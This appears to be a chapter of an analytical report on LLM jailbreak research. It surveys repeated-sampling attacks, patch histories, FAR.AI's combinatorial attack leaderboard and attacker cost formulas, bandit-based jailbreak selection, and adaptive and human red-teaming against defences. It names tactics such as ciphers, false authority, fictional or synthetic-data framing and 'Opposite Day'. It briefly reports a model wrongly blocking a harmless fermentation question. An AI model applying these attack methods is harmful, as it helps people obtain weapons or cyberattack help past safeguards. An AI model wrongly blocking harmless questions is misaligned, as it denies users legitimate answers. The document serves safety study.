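Suppose P, the chance that an attempt fails on a given request, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across requests. The share of requests still unbroken after k attempts is then 1/(k + 1), or 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. The last requests take so long because a few have a P very close to 1. If adding a second jailbreak lowers every P so that the values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, the unbroken share becomes 0.9^k/(k + 1), which is about 4% after 9 attempts and less than one in a million after 99. A modest second jailbreak can therefore save an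 attacker thousands of attempts, as the many-shot prompt did when Hughes and colleagues added it to their method.

Halder and colleagues saw the faster growth on a small Llama model when they added an optimized suffix, but a stronger OpenAI model followed the slower power law. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes both patterns. Its experiments on open-weight models show no clean power law, and it suggests that the apparent change to faster growth comes from the limited size of the test sets. Extrapolating far beyond the number of attempts made is therefore risky.

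Repetition also helps only if the attempts differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that the variation must come from either random changes to the prompt or randomness in the target. Sending the same Base64 string a hundred times to a model that always gives the same answer amounts to one attempt. Hughes and colleagues found that, with 500 attempts, randomly changing the prompt raised the success rate to between 3.5 and 22 times that of repeating the plain request.

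The individual strings the method finds are unreliable jailbreaks. When the researchers sent successful text prompts again, the prompts worked only about 30% of the time on average. An attacker would therefore gain little by sharing a string and would do better to share the program that generates new ones, which lets others reuse the technique without writing anything. However, a provider that monitors accounts should notice thousands of near-copies of one harmful request. The published rates don't reflect such monitoring, and the researchers turned off Gemini's optional safety filter for their tests.

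### How much each patch covered

The table gives the history of each rewrite. "Unclear" means that the studies leave the question open.

| Rewrite | Early test | Success rate then | Developer response | Latest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | Yong and colleagues, 2023: GPT-4, 520 requests, one attempt in each of four languages | 79% | Researchers told OpenAI before publishing; specific fix unclear | *ROK-FORTRESS*, 2026: almost no gap on leading models; Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani not included |
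| Base64 | Wei and colleagues, 2023: GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, 32 requests, one attempt | 34% and 38% | Researchers told both developers; OpenAI probably added a safeguard | Yong and colleagues, 2023: 0.2% on GPT-4; newer models unclear |
| Past tense | Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024: GPT-4o, 100 requests, 20 attempts | 88% | Unclear; the researchers' own patch worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo | Same study, 2024: 78% on o1-preview; newer models unclear |
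| Random changes | *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, 2024: GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 159 requests, up to 10,000 attempts | 89% and 78% | Unclear | Newer closed models unclear |
| Verse | Bisconti and colleagues, 2025: 25 models, 20 poems, one attempt | 62% | Anthropic pointed to its other layers of protection; specific fix unclear | Newer models unclear |

The safeguard against Base64 seems to have blocked that encoding but not encodings in general. Most of the jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* still used ciphers, three years after Base64 had stopped working on GPT-4. Wei and colleagues found a similar limit when they tested Claude 1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to resist role-play. Every role-play attack failed, but at least one other attack worked for each of the 32 requests.

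Developers have defended against translation attacks more broadly. Leading models now refuse harmful requests that have only been translated, even in languages with very different amounts of training text, which would be hard to achieve by blocking languages one at a time. But this protection weakens when the attacker adds a second technique. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) proposes that, in general, attacks a model can resist separately may still work in combination.

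Some weaknesses remain because closing them would also block legitimate work. History students have honest reasons to ask questions in the past tense, and people who defend networks have honest reasons to ask for help with authorized attacks. According to The Spokesman-Review, the security company LayerX got Claude to attack a computer network by telling it that the attack was an authorized test. LayerX reported the loophole to Anthropic, but it was still open weeks later.

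A patch for this whole class of rewrites would have to teach a model that a request means the same thing in any form. Consistency training attempts this by training a model to treat a disguised request as it treats the plain one. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), one version of the method cut the success rate of fixed attack templates on the open-weight Qwen3-8B from 63% to 0%. It also stopped an attacker that had learned from its own attempts and previously succeeded every time. On Gemma-4-E4B, that attacker still succeeded 33% of the time, down from 88%. These are small models, so the results don't show how well the method would work on the leading closed models.

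A newer model can be more vulnerable than its predecessor. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* also tested persuasive rewording, which adds an argument for answering to the request and tries it once, without adapting to the model's response. The rewording succeeded on 0.42% of attempts on Claude Fable 5 and 7.63% on its successor, Fable 5.1. The study did not run its fixed templates on Fable 5.1, so it is unclear whether the newer model is also more vulnerable to them.

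## Recombining published techniques: FAR.AI's test of four 2026 models

A leading model can resist two attacks separately but fail when they are combined, as Claude Sonnet 4 did with translation and a fixed jailbreak. For FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026, Timm and colleagues combined 67 techniques, nearly all of them public, in 1,500 ways. They ran every combination on four models and found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

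### How the attacks fit together

Twenty-three of the techniques are core strategies, which contain the harmful request and can be used alone. One presents the request as a gap in an invented technical manual. Another 21 add context or pressure, such as a persona, a false claim of authority or invented earlier messages in which the model complied. Seventeen change the form of the text, for example by putting it into a cipher or an image. The other six are follow-up messages, such as a request for more detail, which the attacker sends after the model's first answer, whatever it was.

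A customer at the bookshop could combine all four kinds. He might use the proofreading job as the core strategy, claim to work for the publisher, write the title in a simple cipher and then ask for a longer answer.

Even with at most one change of form per attack, the techniques allow more than 100 million combinations. Timm and colleagues therefore drew 1,000 at random and had an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses) choose another 500. Both sets used each of the 23 core strategies about equally often. The red-teamer regularly added techniques that had worked well before and left out those that rarely help, but did not tailor the attacks to any model or domain.

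### Requests and screening

The technical half of the 360 test requests states no harmful purpose. Outside specialists checked that these requests made sense and had little legitimate use. They agreed less on chemistry and explosives than on the other domains, because those subjects overlap more with ordinary industrial work.

The models almost never answered these requests without a jailbreak. Timm and colleagues sent each request ten times. Grok complied at least once with 15 of the 360 requests, Gemini and GPT with one each, and Claude with none. The test therefore isolates the effect of jailbreaks much better than the 2023 test of role-play prompts, in which GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak.

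Running 1,500 combinations on all 360 requests would take 540,000 attempts per model. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least four, they tried it on 24 others, and if it worked on at least half of those, they ran it on all 72 requests in the domain. A combination that works on 75% of requests would pass the first stage about 97% of the time, so this screening should miss few universal jailbreaks.

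### Results by model and domain

The table counts the combinations that were universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Random combinations (of 1,000) | Expert combinations (of 500) | Total | Search cost per universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

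On Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Many of the 448 universal combinations share most of their parts, so they are not 448 separate weaknesses. But each core strategy appeared in only 21 or 22 of the expert's combinations, so the expert's 385 universal ones must involve at least 18 of the 23 strategies, and blocking a few strategies would not have protected Grok.

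The expert's advantage came mostly from knowing what to combine. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said in the Cognitive Revolution interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that almost none of the techniques work alone. He was surprised that many of the best ones resemble persuading a gullible person more than a technical exploit. Expert and random attacks did best on similar combinations of model and domain, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten pairings of Grok and Gemini with the five domains. Expertise made attacks on existing weak points more reliable but did not reveal new ones.

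Timm and colleagues do not report how many whole combinations transferred between models, but their totals imply a minimum. They ran the same 500 expert combinations on Grok and Gemini, and 385 were universal on one model and 231 on the other. Those add up to 616, so at least 116 combinations must have been universal on both, though not necessarily in the same domain. The researchers do show how individual techniques transferred. Some raised success rates on both models in every domain, while others helped only in some cases.

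Most of the successful random combinations were universal in only one domain. The expert's combinations more often covered three or more, and according to Gleave a few attacks covered four. Neither search found a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5, so no attack covered all five domains on that model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* is therefore wrong to suggest that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok that worked in every domain.

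### What the search costs mean

The figures of $58 and $278 are averages. Each is the amount spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the expected cost of finding the first. They imagine an attacker who goes through the combinations in random order, tries each on eight requests and gives a longer test to those that work on at least four:

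expected cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried × redundancy

attempts per combination = 8 + (share that pass the short test) × (103 − 8)

The longer test uses 103 attempts so that it has an 80% chance of accepting a jailbreak that works 85% of the time and a 5% chance of accepting one that works 75% of the time.

Suppose an attempt costs two cents and a tenth of the combinations pass the short test. Testing a combination then takes 17.5 attempts on average and costs 35 cents. If one combination in 50 is universal, the expected cost of finding one is $17.50. A redundancy factor raises this figure when the successful combinations are near-copies of each other, so a redundancy of 2 would double it to $35. This factor is debatable because an attacker who draws at random from a fixed list will find a success just as quickly whether or not the successes are similar,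 though similar jailbreaks may be easier for a developer to patch all at once.

Outside biology, the estimated costs range from $102 to $206 on Grok and from $307 to $581 on Gemini, depending on the domain. For cyber requests on Grok, the estimate is $206, but FAR.AI's announcement gives $24. The costs also depend on the attacker's method. Without the short test, the median across Grok's five domains rises from $164 to $925. Grok was the cheapest to break, and Gemini the next cheapest, in every variation the researchers tried. All the estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, which would take time and skill to build.

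When a search finds nothing, the number of successes is zero and the formula gives no finite cost. The researchers instead calculate the highest success rate that is still compatible with finding nothing. If a share r of all combinations is universal, the chance of missing them all in N random draws is (1 − r)^N. Setting this to 5% gives:

r ≈ 3/N

For 1,000 random combinations, r is about 0.3%, or one in 333. A search at that rate would cost about $14,200 on average. The real rate could be much lower, or zero, in which case random search would never succeed, so $14,200 is a lower bound on the average cost. An attacker could still get lucky and succeed on the first day, and the bound doesn't apply to someone with a better method than random search. The bound is the same for Claude, GPT and biology on the two weaker models, so it can't be used to rank them.

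FAR.AI's claim that costs vary "over a hundredfold" compares simple averages for Grok and Gemini with a bound from the more complicated formula. Using the same formula for all four models gives a smaller but still very large gap. In the domains where Grok and Gemini failed, the bound is at least 69 times the cost on Grok and at least 24 times the cost on Gemini.

### Why Claude and GPT held

Timm and colleagues attribute the strong results to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic deployed its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI deployed several layers with ChatGPT Agent that July. Timm and colleagues also found no universal jailbreaks for the two companies' previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

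An outside tester can't switch these layers off one at a time to see which one stops an attack, but Timm and colleagues recorded how often each provider's system blocked a plain request before the model wrote anything. The table gives these rates for the technical requests, alongside the estimated cost of a first universal jailbreak.

| Domain | Grok: blocked | Grok: cost | Gemini: blocked | Gemini: cost | GPT: blocked | Claude: blocked |
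|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39% | $102 | 3% | $307 | 3% | 100% |
| Biological | 81% | none found | 97% | none found | 81% | 100% |
| Radiological/nuclear | 3% | $136 | 0% | $393 | 20% | 100% |
| Explosives | 0% | $164 | 0% | $316 | 6% | 100% |
| Cyber | 0% | $206 | 0% | $581 | 81% | 100% |

Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok or Gemini, and biology is also the domain where their systems blocked the most plain requests. But early blocking can't fully explain which domains resist attack. GPT resisted every attack on chemistry and explosives even though its system blocked few of the plain requests, so its refusal training or a later check probably stopped them. Grok's system blocked 39% of the chemical requests, yet chemistry was the easiest domain to break.

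Gleave thinks biology is ahead because developers started there and because safeguards take about a year to prepare. It is also easier to separate dangerous from harmless knowledge in biology than in chemistry. International treaties already name the chemical weapons, and the knowledge needed to make them overlaps with legitimate industry.

Asked to choose a single defence, Gleave picked a monitor that reads the whole exchange, with the model required to reason in writing before it answers. A jailbroken model usually still describes in its reasoning the harmful thing it is about to do, which makes the attack easy to detect. An attacker who wants long, detailed help has to keep the model complying for thousands of words without triggering any monitor. Gleave had thought for a decade that attackers would always win such contests, but he now believes defenders have the advantage on this problem.

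Strict blocking also hinders ordinary users. When Gleave asked Claude Fable 5 how sake ferments, the system treated this as a biology question and passed him to a weaker model. FAR.AI's ranking does not penalize such mistakes. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that does, by measuring how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

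### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI has turned the test into a requirement, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must ensure that no known or easily discovered combination of these techniques reliably gets usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Competing products already have this protection, though a model that meets the standard may still be vulnerable to other attacks.

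FAR.AI argues that every leading model needs this protection because attackers can try another model when one refuses. The argument depends on whether the other model's answers are good enough to use. The graders checked answers for detail and relevance, but not correctness. In the interview, Gleave cited a study in which jailbreaks cut a model's accuracy by up to 92%, but *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* found little loss on newer models, so developers can't rely on jailbroken answers being wrong.

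According to Gleave, one company may treat a jailbreak as its highest priority while another says a fix is not on its roadmap. A common severity scale, such as the Frontier Model Forum's, might reduce such differences. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the Forum's draft includes a score for ease of discovery. FAR.AI's search cost could be one measure of that.

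### One technique, two discoverers

Someone can also find a strong combination without looking for one. In August 2025, a researcher was developing monitors to catch AI agents that misbehave. To get realistic examples, the researcher built a program that asked language models to write fictional records of agents doing harm. In September, the researcher tried the program's prompt in an ordinary chat window and found that, with small changes, it worked as a jailbreak for almost any request. The researcher took two to three hours to make it reliable on one model and about three days to confirm that the same prompt worked on three of the four leading models at the time.

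The prompt presents the harmful answer as synthetic data (made-up examples for research) and adds several other techniques, including an appeal to authority and a persona. Others had already published all of these techniques. The researcher began reporting the jailbreak to developers that month and has not released the text. Soon afterwards Pliny, a pseudonymous jailbreaker, independently used a similar synthetic-data framing against GPT-5.2, even though the first prompt was private. This is a single case, but Shukla and colleagues also note that many supposedly new jailbreaks are rediscoveries of known techniques.

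The researcher later tested the prompt on 23 models with 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks, and counted an answer as a success only if the grader gave it a perfect score. The prompt succeeded every time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but never on Claude Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.6. In 2025, Grok 4 was one of the easiest models to break, but Grok 4.5 gave only one partly complete harmful answer.

The Grok results are some of the best evidence that jailbreak techniques keep working longer than individual prompts. One prompt had almost stopped working by Grok 4.5, yet hundreds of FAR.AI's new combinations of public techniques worked on the same model. The comparison is imperfect because the two tests used different requests and graders, and it is unclear whether the developer patched the prompt or improved the model more generally. Still, the results are consistent with those from 2023 on GPT-3.5,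 where rewording blocked role-play prompts restored some of their success.

### Choosing among known jailbreaks

Shukla and colleagues matched jailbreaks to models using learning algorithms from work on the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to spend some coins on finding the best machine and the rest on playing it.

Trying all 70 jailbreaks in the collection on each of 9,036 practice questions would take about 630,000 attempts. A bandit algorithm instead tries one jailbreak per question. In one version, called EXP3, every jailbreak starts with the same chance of selection, and its chance rises after a success. The increase is larger for jailbreaks that are seldom picked, to make up for their fewer opportunities. The attacker then uses the results from the practice questions to choose jailbreaks for the real ones.

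With five different jailbreaks per question, this method reached an average success rate of up to 97% on the 15 open-weight models, roughly double the rate for the questions alone. The preferences also transferred well between related models. Those learned on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model succeeded 87% of the time on the 27-billion-parameter version, two percentage points below those learned on the larger model itself. Preferences learned on other subjects worked almost as well as those learned on the subject of the attack.

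FAR.AI also removed the 60 best jailbreaks to see what an attacker could do with the ten worst. Several algorithms still succeeded at least 50% of the time, compared with about 20% for random choice. The gap is large mainly because choosing at random among bad jailbreaks works much less often than asking the questions plainly, and 50% is only slightly better than asking plainly.

The small trial on Grok, which had a 21% success rate, is weak evidence about closed models in general, and FAR.AI's results are a much better guide. Some of the trial's successes may not be due to the jailbreaks, since open models answer many of the questions without one.

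### Attackers who adapt

The bandit algorithm learns which text to send but never changes the text in response to an answer. FAR.AI's attacks also use fixed text. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that the adaptive methods they left out can work especially well against the strongest models. Gleave considers attacks especially powerful when they use persuasion to get most of the way to a jailbreak and then an automated search to make it reliable.

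Cisco (2026) tested 15 closed models with single prompts and with longer conversations, in which the attacker could rephrase a refused request, add context or escalate gradually. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the success rate was higher in conversations, rising from about 18% to 73% on Gemini 3 Pro and from the low single digits to between 11% and 16% on Anthropic's models. On Amazon's Nova models, conversations succeeded less often than single prompts, by about 35 percentage points on Nova Lite. Fixed prompts therefore usually understate what an adaptive attacker can do, but a model's score on one test doesn't predict its score on the other.

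Attack success also depends on the model's settings. Turning on reasoning roughly halved the share of conversations that succeeded against Grok 4.1 Fast. FAR.AI ran Grok 4.5 at its highest reasoning level, so Grok 4.5 may be even easier to jailbreak at lower levels.

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also have weaknesses that FAR.AI's fixed list could not reveal. Gleave estimates that a determined expert can break the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models within weeks. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that by late 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had found universal jailbreaks in every leading model it examined, though finding them had become much harder.

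Newer models still fail occasionally. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes both single prompts and conversations, puts the chance that one attempt gets past chemical weapons safeguards at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, both from November 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that chemical and biological safeguards weaken when the attacker keeps trying.

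## Attacks made for a single request

FAR.AI sent fixed texts to every model, without changing them after a refusal. A person who wants one particular answer can read the refusal, guess what caused it and try again in different words. If this works, the result is a bespoke attack. Language models can now do the rewriting too.

Bespoke attacks seem likely to outlast reusable ones, because a developer can't block a text that nobody has written yet. Tests across model updates support the idea that the procedure for producing these texts lasts longer, but the individual texts may stop working as quickly as any shared prompt.

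### Attempt, feedback and revision

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes most adaptive attacks as a loop with four steps. The attacker proposes prompts, scores the responses, selects the most promising attempts and uses them to update the next prompts. The bookshop customer who asked about the butler's alibi did this in his head. He thought of a question, noticed which answers gave something away, dropped the topics that led to refusals and asked more about the others.

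In 2023, Chao and colleagues automated the process of writing and revising jailbreak prompts with PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement). One language model, the attacker, writes a prompt for a single harmful request. The target model responds, and a judge model scores how close the response comes to a full answer. The attacker then uses the earlier prompts, responses and scores to write a new version. PAIR doesn't need the target's weights, so it can attack closed models. Its prompts are ordinary sentences, so a perplexity filter rarely flags them. A related method, TAP, adds a model that discards unpromising prompts before they reach the target.

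Using feedback from the target model reduces the number of attempts an attack needs. Best-of-N changes prompts at random, without using earlier refusals, and may need thousands of tries. In *All in How You Ask for It*, Takemoto (2024) gave PAIR, which revises its prompts based on the model's responses, at most 25 tries per question on GPT-3.5. Its successful attacks took about four tries on average.

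Takemoto also tested a simpler loop, in which the target model rewrites the request in milder language and then answers the rewritten version. He used the 390 questions from Shen and colleagues' study of shared prompts. The table gives the share of questions for which the attack succeeded at least once on the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5.

| Method | All 390 questions | 30 questions about illegal activity |
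|---|---|---|
| Plain question, 25 tries | 34.4% | 0% |
| Shared prompts, 24 per question | 51.3% | 10.0% |
| PAIR, up to 25 tries | 72.8% | 26.7% |
| Takemoto's loop, up to 25 tries | 81.0% | 60.0% |

The last column is more informative, because GPT-3.5 refused all of those questions when Takemoto asked them plainly. Some of the successes may still be answers to a milder question, since repeated rewriting can change the meaning of a request. Takemoto warns of this, and his method therefore restarts from up to five different versions of the original. Another copy of GPT-3.5 judged whether each response answered the question directly, but not whether the answer would be useful.

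The rewrites worked best when the target model wrote them itself. When Google's Gemini Pro rewrote the questions for GPT-3.5, the success rate fell from 81.0% to 65.1%. When GPT-3.5 rewrote them for Gemini Pro, it fell from 83.3% to 67.1%. So these prompts probably fit their target in ways that another model can't fully reproduce.

### Human conversations against hardened models

By 2024, several research groups had trained models that resisted nearly every automated attack in the usual tests. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had people attack four of these models, all based on Meta's Llama 3 8B. Two of the defences, RR and CYGNET, disrupt a model's internal activity when it starts to produce something harmful. LAT trains a model to behave safely even when someone disturbs that activity. DERTA trains it to stop partway through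 a harmful answer and refuse.

The attackers were experienced red-teamers, most of whom had tested at least three leading models before release. They used an ordinary chat interface and had up to 30 minutes for each of 240 HarmBench requests. If the first person succeeded only partly, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result. A jailbreak counted only if the red-teamer, a reviewer and GPT-4o all accepted it. For comparison, the researchers ran six automated attacks, including GCG and PAIR, each of which had to succeed with a single message.

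| Defence | Human conversations | At least one of six automated attacks | PAIR alone | Average time per human success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% | 13.9 minutes |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% | 17.3 minutes |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 29.6% | 12.6 minutes |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (its developers' figure) | 0% (its developers' figure) | 16.5 minutes |

PAIR also revises its prompts after each failure, yet it succeeded on fewer than 6% of requests against RR and LAT, so feedback alone was evidently not enough. The humans also had experience, a choice of three temperature settings and as many messages as they could send in half an hour. About 92% of their successes took more than one message. The experiment can't show which of these advantages mattered most, and Li and colleagues warn against treating it as a fair contest between people and programs. It favoured the programs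 in some respects, because two of the automated attacks could use the models' weights and the human jailbreaks had to pass a stricter review.

The times in the table leave out failed attempts and the reviewers' work, so each success took more than a quarter of an hour of skilled labour. Some subjects took far longer. The red-teamers spent 240 hours on 43 questions for a fifth model, from which the researchers had tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge. Their success rate was about 26 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined, but few of them had studied biology, and they struggled to get technical answers within the usual half hour.

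The red-teamers' comments also show that much of a bespoke attack can come from earlier ones. Every conversation was new, but they reused techniques and sometimes even text. One red-teamer used the same style of input in many of the CYGNET conversations. Several relied on "Opposite Day", a game in which the model has to say the reverse of what it normally would. The game worked well on DERTA and CYGNET but hardly ever on LAT, where the same people had to find other tactics. RR started writing gibberish when certain words came up, so they first set up harmless code words with the model.

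### Automated attacks on twelve defences

The weak results for automated attacks may be due more to the attacks than to the defences. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that most tests of new defences are too easy because the tester either resends old jailbreaks or runs a general-purpose attack that ignores how the defence works. They attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one, and succeeded more than 90% of the time on most of them. For most of the 12, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

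Only two of the 12 defences are against jailbreaks, so the headline result is mostly about a different threat. The other ten protect against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in an email, file or web page hijack a model working for someone else. The two problems are similar, but a hijacked assistant may only have to send a message or delete a file, which is not harmful in itself.

Nasr and colleagues attacked two jailbreak defences: RPO, which adds optimized text to the model's instructions, and Circuit Breakers, the line of research that also produced RR and CYGNET. Their attacker was a language model without safety training. It wrote a prompt, received the response and a score, and tried again, for five rounds. It ran 32 such sessions for each request, and reinforcement learning then adjusted its weights to favour outputs that had scored well. On HarmBench requests, this attack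 succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers. GCG, the suffix search, reached 96% against RPO.

In Li and colleagues' experiment, six standard automated attacks together broke RR on 8.3% of requests, and people broke it on 51.7%. The two studies may have used different versions of the defence, and they graded answers differently, so the gap between 51.7% and 100% is approximate. Even so, essentially the same defence looked strong, mediocre or useless depending on the attacker.

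The 100% figure doesn't measure how much computing power or how many attempts an attack needs. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and they consider a defence broken even if breaking it takes a cluster of processors a whole day. Their jailbreak attack made 160 attempts per request, which a company that monitors its accounts might well notice. They also tested each defence on its own rather than as part of a commercial product with several layers of defence.

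The researchers also tested the prompt-injection defences in a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants beat every challenge. On a selected subset, they succeeded in all cases, compared with 69% for an automated search. This compares one program with the best result from hundreds of people, so it doesn't show that a typical person would do better than the program. The search also got past three of the four detectors more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time, but it could see each detector's confidence score, which a commercial service has no reason to reveal.

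The successful prompts were often unoriginal. When a defence only added text to the model's instructions, Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with it and without it. One prompt that beat RPO presented the request as a document in a spy thriller, a trick ChatGPT users already knew in 2022. RPO had been trained to stop a set of example attacks, so the attacker only had to write one outside that set.

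### Success rates after model updates

Takemoto (2024) compared fixed, shared prompts with his own search method, which wrote new prompts for each model snapshot. On the March, June and November 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5, the shared prompts' success rate fell from 77.2% to 66.1% and then to 51.3%. The search method's success rate stayed above 80% on all three.

These figures understate how much effectiveness the shared prompts had lost. Takemoto counted a question as a success if any of 24 prompts worked. On the November snapshot, plain questions succeeded 34.4% of the time with a similar number of tries. The shared prompts raised that rate by only about 17 percentage points, while the new prompts raised it by about 47. Shen and colleagues measured the average prompt's success on the same snapshots and found a much steeper fall.

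In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (2024), now better known as *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues tested a range of attacks that don't need a model's weights. They repeated the tests every two weeks on the versions OpenAI was then offering. On 16 February 2024, OpenAI switched the name "GPT-3.5" from the June 2023 version to a new one, and every attack except PAIR became less effective. Handwritten prompts and most translations and encodings largely stopped working. PAIR differed less from other search methods, since Chu and colleagues also describe TAP and GPTFuzz, a program that mutates existing jailbreaks, as relatively stable.

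Almost nothing changed on GPT-4, where only a handwritten prompt and Base64 became slightly less effective. But the name "GPT-4" referred to the same June 2023 version throughout, so these results only show how attacks fare without a major update.

In the same study's main test, Base64 still succeeded on 49% of questions put to GPT-4, compared with 38% for the plain questions. Yong and colleagues had measured a 0.2% success rate for Base64 on the same version with more harmful requests. Whatever safeguard OpenAI had added evidently didn't stop the encoding on every kind of question.

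Fixed prompts may decline faster because they are easier to recognize. AIM, the shortest of the three handwritten prompts that Chu and colleagues tested, averages 383 tokens, nearly all of them identical from one request to the next. When they put Prompt-Guard, a small detector, in front of the models, the handwritten prompts stopped working almost entirely. PAIR's average success rate fell only from 61% to 53%, though it fell to 17% with eight defences running together. Takemoto found a similar difference when he added reminders to behave responsibly before and after the user's question. The shared prompts lost 30% of their success rate, and PAIR lost about 8%.

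Recent evidence is more limited. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes a test in which an attacker probes the model, adapts and escalates over several messages, using strategies from the company's own red-teaming. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as its recent predecessors, particularly GPT-5.5. OpenAI was still changing the test and calls the results "directional rather than definitive", but they suggest that the model's own resistance to adaptive attacks hadn't clearly improved from one generation to the next. The test leaves out the classifiers that surround the model in the product, so it doesn't show how hard the product is to jailbreak. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak when it tested Sol with its safeguards switched on.

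Developers can use the loop as well. Before the release, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI processor, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and it planned to keep searching afterwards. A developer that runs a procedure first can train against the prompts it finds, though an attacker may still get different ones.

### Prompts and procedures

Neither comparison over time establishes how long a bespoke prompt lasts. Takemoto sent the same shared texts to each snapshot, but his loop wrote new texts every time. A fair test would send the rewrites that worked in March, unchanged, to the November version, but he doesn't report one. Chu and colleagues don't say whether they generated new PAIR prompts for each fortnightly test. If they did, PAIR's stable results show only that the procedure kept working. If they reused the old prompts, the results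 are evidence that individual prompts can survive an update.

An attack made for a single request could last longer than a universal one or stop working sooner. A prompt that one person used once never appears on Reddit, so a developer can find it only in its own records and has little reason to train against it. But a search for an attack stops at the first wording that works, and that wording may depend on some accident of the current version that an update could remove.

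The limited evidence suggests that the prompts are fragile. PAIR prompts that Chu and colleagues made for Vicuna, an open-weight model, succeeded 76% of the time on that model. On seven other models, they averaged 38%, no better than the plain questions, which averaged 39%. Switching models is usually a bigger change than updating one, so this doesn't prove that an update would have the same effect. But successful prompts in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* usually failed when tried a second time, even on the same model.

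An attacker who already has the answer doesn't need the prompt again. The next request needs a new prompt, and the attacker can run the same program to get it. PAIR's instructions to its attacker model are a reusable text, much as DAN was, but PAIR doesn't send them to the target model, so the target can't be trained to recognize them. A red-teamer can reuse favourite tactics in the same way. The claim that bespoke attacks outlive reusable ones therefore compares a method with a piece of text.

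Some procedures don't last. Within a year of its introduction, PAIR had little success against RR and LAT, and Opposite Day had little success against LAT. Developers can train against a procedure's typical output, even if they never see its instructions. Nasr and colleagues then broke Circuit Breakers with a stronger loop. An attacker who can adapt will often find another way in, but may need more attempts, more skill or a better program each time the defences improve.

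### When a reusable jailbreak pays

An attacker who has several requests can make a new attack for each one or look for a jailbreak that works on all of them. The choice depends on three costs. Let F be the cost of finding the reusable jailbreak, b the cost of a bespoke attack on one request, and c the cost of applying the reusable jailbreak to one request. For n requests:

cost of bespoke attacks = b × n

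cost of a reusable jailbreak = F + c × n

If b is larger than c, the reusable jailbreak becomes cheaper once:

n > F / (b − c)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the search for a reusable attack costs $600, each reuse costs $2 and a bespoke attack costs $8. Reuse saves the attacker $6 per request, so the attacker breaks even after 100 requests.

Those requests have to come before the patch. At five requests a day, the attacker needs 20 days to break even. If the developer patches the jailbreak on day 10, the attacker has spent $700 on 50 answers that would have cost $400 with bespoke attacks. If the patch comes on day 40, 200 answers have cost $1,000 instead of $1,600. For an attacker who sends r requests a day, the shortest lifespan that makes the search worthwhile is:

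days needed = F / (r × (b − c))

A faster attacker gets more use out of a short-lived jailbreak before it is patched, but a sudden burst of requests may draw attention and lead to an earlier patch.

The jailbreak may also fail on some requests. If it works on a share s of them and the attacker uses bespoke attacks for the rest, the average saving per request falls from b − c to s × b − c. In the invented example, a jailbreak that works on 75% of requests saves $4 per request and breaks even after 150 requests. One that works on 25% saves nothing, because trying it costs $2 per request and it saves an average of $2 on bespoke attacks. This is one reason why the share of requests a jailbreak must work on to count as "universal" matters to an attacker's budget.

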